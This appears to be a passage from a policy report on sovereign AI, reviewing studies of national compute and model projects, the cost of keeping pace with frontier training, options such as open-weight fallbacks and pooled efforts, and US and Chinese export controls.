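CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) adds that 40 per cent of the countries have only one project. Four-fifths of the projects launched in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure. Like Meinhardt and colleagues, CNAS concludes that a national data centre mostly moves a country's exposure from one American supplier to another.

Governments are somewhat more independent in models, because they can keep the weights they download. Of about 63 model projects, 25 disclose which existing model they built on, and 14 of those used Llama, from the American company Meta. Another 21 projects trained a model from scratch, about twice as many as at the end of 2024. All of these are far behind the frontier, though some are useful. For example, CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the Swiss model Apertus to translate confidential documents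 and got better results than with a Llama model.

### The Carnegie and Tony Blair Institute studies

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, compares India, which has many engineers and 1.4 billion people, with the UAE, which has capital and a centralised government. The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. Joshi finds that this spending has deepened its reliance on the United States in place of China. India's public computing pool also consists entirely of American chips. If neither the UAE's spending nor India's large market brings independence, smaller countries are unlikely to achieve it.

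Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds strength in a few areas and spreads its remaining dependence among partners. Brookings (2026) uses the same term and advises governments to map their dependencies layer by layer and diversify suppliers. Joshi's main example is a February 2026 agreement under which G42, an Emirati university and the American chip company Cerebras will build a supercomputer in India. The UAE pays, and Indian rules govern the machine and its data. India gains a second foreign source of computing, but the chips are still American.

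Joshi also argues that the UAE's investments in American companies have secured it reliable access to frontier AI. But five days before the essay appeared on 17 June, Anthropic had switched off its two newest models everywhere, including the UAE. The investments may well help the UAE negotiate chip licences, but they did not protect it from the order to switch off the models.

The Tony Blair Institute's study is broader. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, sort what governments do into three approaches:

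- **Control** means owning a system or having legal command of it, as Japan does with its planned FugakuNEXT supercomputer.
- **Steer** means influencing other people's systems through regulation, purchasing and standards.
- **Depend** means relying on foreign suppliers, either on negotiated terms that build local skills or by taking whatever they sell.

A government can make a different choice for each of electricity, chips, data, models and applications. The study applies the scheme to Japan, the UAE, Kenya, France, India and Brazil. The scheme is useful for describing a strategy, but the institute assigned the categories by judgement and did not measure results. For example, a government that writes rules for foreign developers counts as steering even if the developers change nothing.

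Song and colleagues accept that every country needs some domestic computing for services such as health care and national security, but they think governments often exaggerate how much they need.

### Why a flat budget falls behind

Woodward and Rogoyski provide the figures for a rough calculation. They cite estimates by Epoch AI that the hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run have become 2.4 times as expensive each year since 2016, and 3.5 times as expensive each year since 2020. If costs grow by a factor of $g$ a year, a budget that pays for one frontier run today will pay for this share of one after $t$ years:

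$$\text{share of a frontier run} = \frac{1}{g^{t}}$$

Better algorithms work in the other direction. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability has halved about every eight months, so repeating today's best model after $t$ years takes this fraction of today's computing:

$$\text{computing for today's capability} = 2^{-12t/8}$$

| Years from now | Share of a frontier run that the flat budget buys | Computing needed to match today's frontier model |
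|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% to 42% | 35% of today's |
| 2 | 8% to 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 2% to 7% (1/43 to 1/14) | 4% (1/23) |

A country that could spend $500 million on one training run could match the frontier today. In three years, a frontier run would cost between $6.9 billion and $21 billion. For comparison, Mistral has raised about $7.7 billion in total. After those three years, though, the country could reproduce today's frontier model with about $22 million worth of computing.

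The country could also spend its full $500 million in the third year and get a much better model than today's, because better algorithms would have made its computing about 23 times as effective. But the frontier developers would benefit from better algorithms too, and because they would also spend more each year, they would have passed that level after 16 to 20 months. The country would therefore be another 16 to 20 months behind them by the end of the third year. On these assumptions, a country with a flat budget would fall about half a year further behind every year.

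These calculations depend on trends that may change. Woodward and Rogoyski note that growth in frontier computing may be slowing because power, capital and data are running short, which would narrow the gap. If algorithms improved more slowly and the computing needed halved only once a year, today's capability would still take an eighth of the computing after three years. The calculations also assume that national teams learn the best methods immediately, although frontier developers keep many of them secret. They leave out the cost of research staff, which makes up a quarter to a half of development costs and does not fall when algorithms improve.

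SK Telecom trained the South Korean model in the CNAS index, which is below the frontier, on between 1,024 and 1,536 chips for about 73 days, or at most 2.7 million chip-hours. At the average price that suppliers bid to India's computing pool, that would cost a little over $3 million, though SK Telecom's chips may be more expensive than the average chip there. The model uses 33 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the formula in the EU's guidelines, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, a fifth of the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

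### Four responses

Governments that want more control have four main options, and most of them will combine several.

| Response | Likely cost | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train frontier models at home | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, and more each year | A foreign developer or government withdrawing a model | Chip supply; falling behind | Mainly domestic developers and their political supporters |
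| Run licensed or open-weight models locally | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | The same, for models already on local machines | Chip supply; no right to the next version | Woodward and Rogoyski; Song and colleagues |
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Little money, but possibly investment or limits on ties with China | Sudden withdrawal without notice or explanation | The other government breaking its promise | Woodward and Rogoyski; Song and colleagues |
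| Pool effort with other countries | Shared, and different for each project | Being too small to afford computing or attract suppliers | Slow joint decisions; chip supply | Joshi; Brookings; Woodward and Rogoyski |

Training at the frontier gives the most control over models, but hardly any country can pay for it year after year. A smaller project can still be worthwhile if it keeps a skilled team together or serves a neglected language. But a government that pays for a modest national model may then feel obliged to make its ministries use it.

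Running models locally is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and that a team able to test and run models costs tens of millions a year. For the largest models, hardware is a bigger problem than downloading the model. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run its open-weight model Kimi K3. At the costs used above, one such installation would cost about $5.6 million, and a national service would need many.

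The US government follows similar advice. In June 2026 it directed its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of important systems. Ministries in other countries have even less reason than US agencies to depend on one American developer.

A guarantee of access would be most valuable to countries that want the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking the US government for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if Washington breaks the agreement. None of the published agreements in the earlier cases contains all four. A government with something Washington needs has a better chance of getting them. The Netherlands, for instance, has ASML, whose machines every advanced chipmaker uses.

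Such negotiations could take place through the Commerce Department's programme for exporting American AI, which opened to company applications in April 2026. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) warns that the programme may fail unless it satisfies foreign demands for control. But a commentary in Lawfare (2026) doubts that the administration will offer what many partners want, since they are hedging against changes in American policy. Partners would find it hard to believe a promise of access from a government that might change its rules in the next security scare.

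Pooling resources would help most with cost. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) calls the position of every state except the United States and China the "N-2 problem" and proposes that the others coordinate and specialise. One country might supply electricity, another data and a third engineers. But each would have to trust the others to keep supplying their parts. The EU has decades of experience with joint projects, and it still had to extend a deadline for its AI gigafactories because member states had not approved their contributions.

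### How good a fallback are open weights?

An open-weight model protects a country from a foreign order only if it is good enough to do the work. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skills (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The estimate is based on narrow tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks, and covers only models released before Kimi K3.

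The institute then tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the newest frontier models but above the previous best open-weight model. The tests were preliminary and covered only cyber skills, so they do not show how well the model would handle tax letters or medical records. They suggest that a country defending its networks would lose important cyber capabilities if it had to fall back on open-weight models.

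Still, a lag of four to seven months is much shorter than the 16 to 20 months that a flat national budget would produce in the example above. The two figures measure different things, but most governments would probably get a better model by downloading one than by training their own.

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so both the Chinese and US governments could interfere with their use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the United States had neither banned these models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over the alleged copying of American models, and was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls on published weights can work only at certain chokepoints. Controls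 would be easier to enforce against a cloud company that hosts Kimi K3 for customers than against a ministry that has its own copy.

The supply of new models is more vulnerable. In November the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, while American developers were making it harder to train on their models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how both steps threaten methods Chinese developers have long relied on. If the next Chinese model is late or weak as a result, even a country that never buys from an American lab could suffer.

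China may also restrict its own AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* interprets the proposal as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

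If China adopts the draft unchanged, countries can keep using the weights they already have. It is unclear whether a developer would need a licence before publishing its next strong model, and how readily the government would grant one. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable, but ministries in other countries cannot rely on that assurance when planning critical services.

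Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. The warning is fair about future versions and hidden flaws, but it overstates the danger of a shutdown, because developers cannot control weights once they are published. Nvidia and other companies campaigning for open weights concede this in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The same lack of control means that nobody can recall a dangerous version.

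### Galileo and the cost of waiting

Europe has duplicated an American system before, when it built Galileo as an alternative to GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that American promises of access would be even less credible for AI than for GPS, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders. On this view, security justifies some duplication, and the United States will cause more of it each time it cuts off its allies' access.

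Song and colleagues see a greater danger in delay. A country that waits for its own AI goes without better public services and higher productivity in the meantime, and may become more dependent on countries that moved faster. The outage of June 2026 lasted 19 days, about 5 per cent of a year. If the harm from an outage were proportional to its length, a country could suffer one like it every year and still lose far less than by postponing AI for a year.

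For an office that drafts letters, the harm from an interruption is probably roughly proportional to its length, because staff can catch up later. The harm is not proportional for a hospital or a power company under cyberattack, where a single day's interruption could do lasting damage. The argument for fast adoption is therefore strong for most government work but weak for work that can't be interrupted.

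Singh and Sengupta's planning model helps to locate the disagreement. Besides the sovereignty score, it includes openness, $O$, on a scale from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full participation in foreign clouds, models and research). Openness brings benefits that gradually level off, while exposure to foreign decisions rises steadily. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost, as Singh and Sengupta do, and solving for $O$ gives the best level, provided that it falls between 0 and 1:

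$$O^{*} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,g}{\lambda p} - \frac{1}{k}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight a government puts on sovereignty, $g$ (which earlier meant the growth of training costs) and $k$ describe the benefits of openness, $p$ is the harm from exposure, and $\lambda$ is the government's sensitivity to risk. Those who want another Galileo think $p$ is high, while those who want rapid adoption think $g$ is high. The June order was a reason to raise estimates of $p$, but nobody has measured either value well. In the model, exposure also does steady harm, whereas a country may go unharmed for years and then lose a service in one evening.

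The argument for adoption also tends to neglect the risk of dependence. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) warns that public spending on AI in Britain can entrench reliance on overseas companies if the government does not coordinate it with industrial policy. Fast adoption is safer if governments require portable data and interchangeable models from the first contract, which costs much less than rebuilding the software later.

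Galileo allowed both adoption and a backup, since most new phones receive European and American signals and keep working if one fails. A ministry can do something similar by using the best foreign model every day and keeping an open-weight model on its own machines. Unlike Galileo, this backup will usually be worse than the main system. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers plus an open-weight fallback, with regular tests of switching for the most critical services. Such a test would show a hospital which tasks the weaker model can handle and which its staff would have to do themselves.
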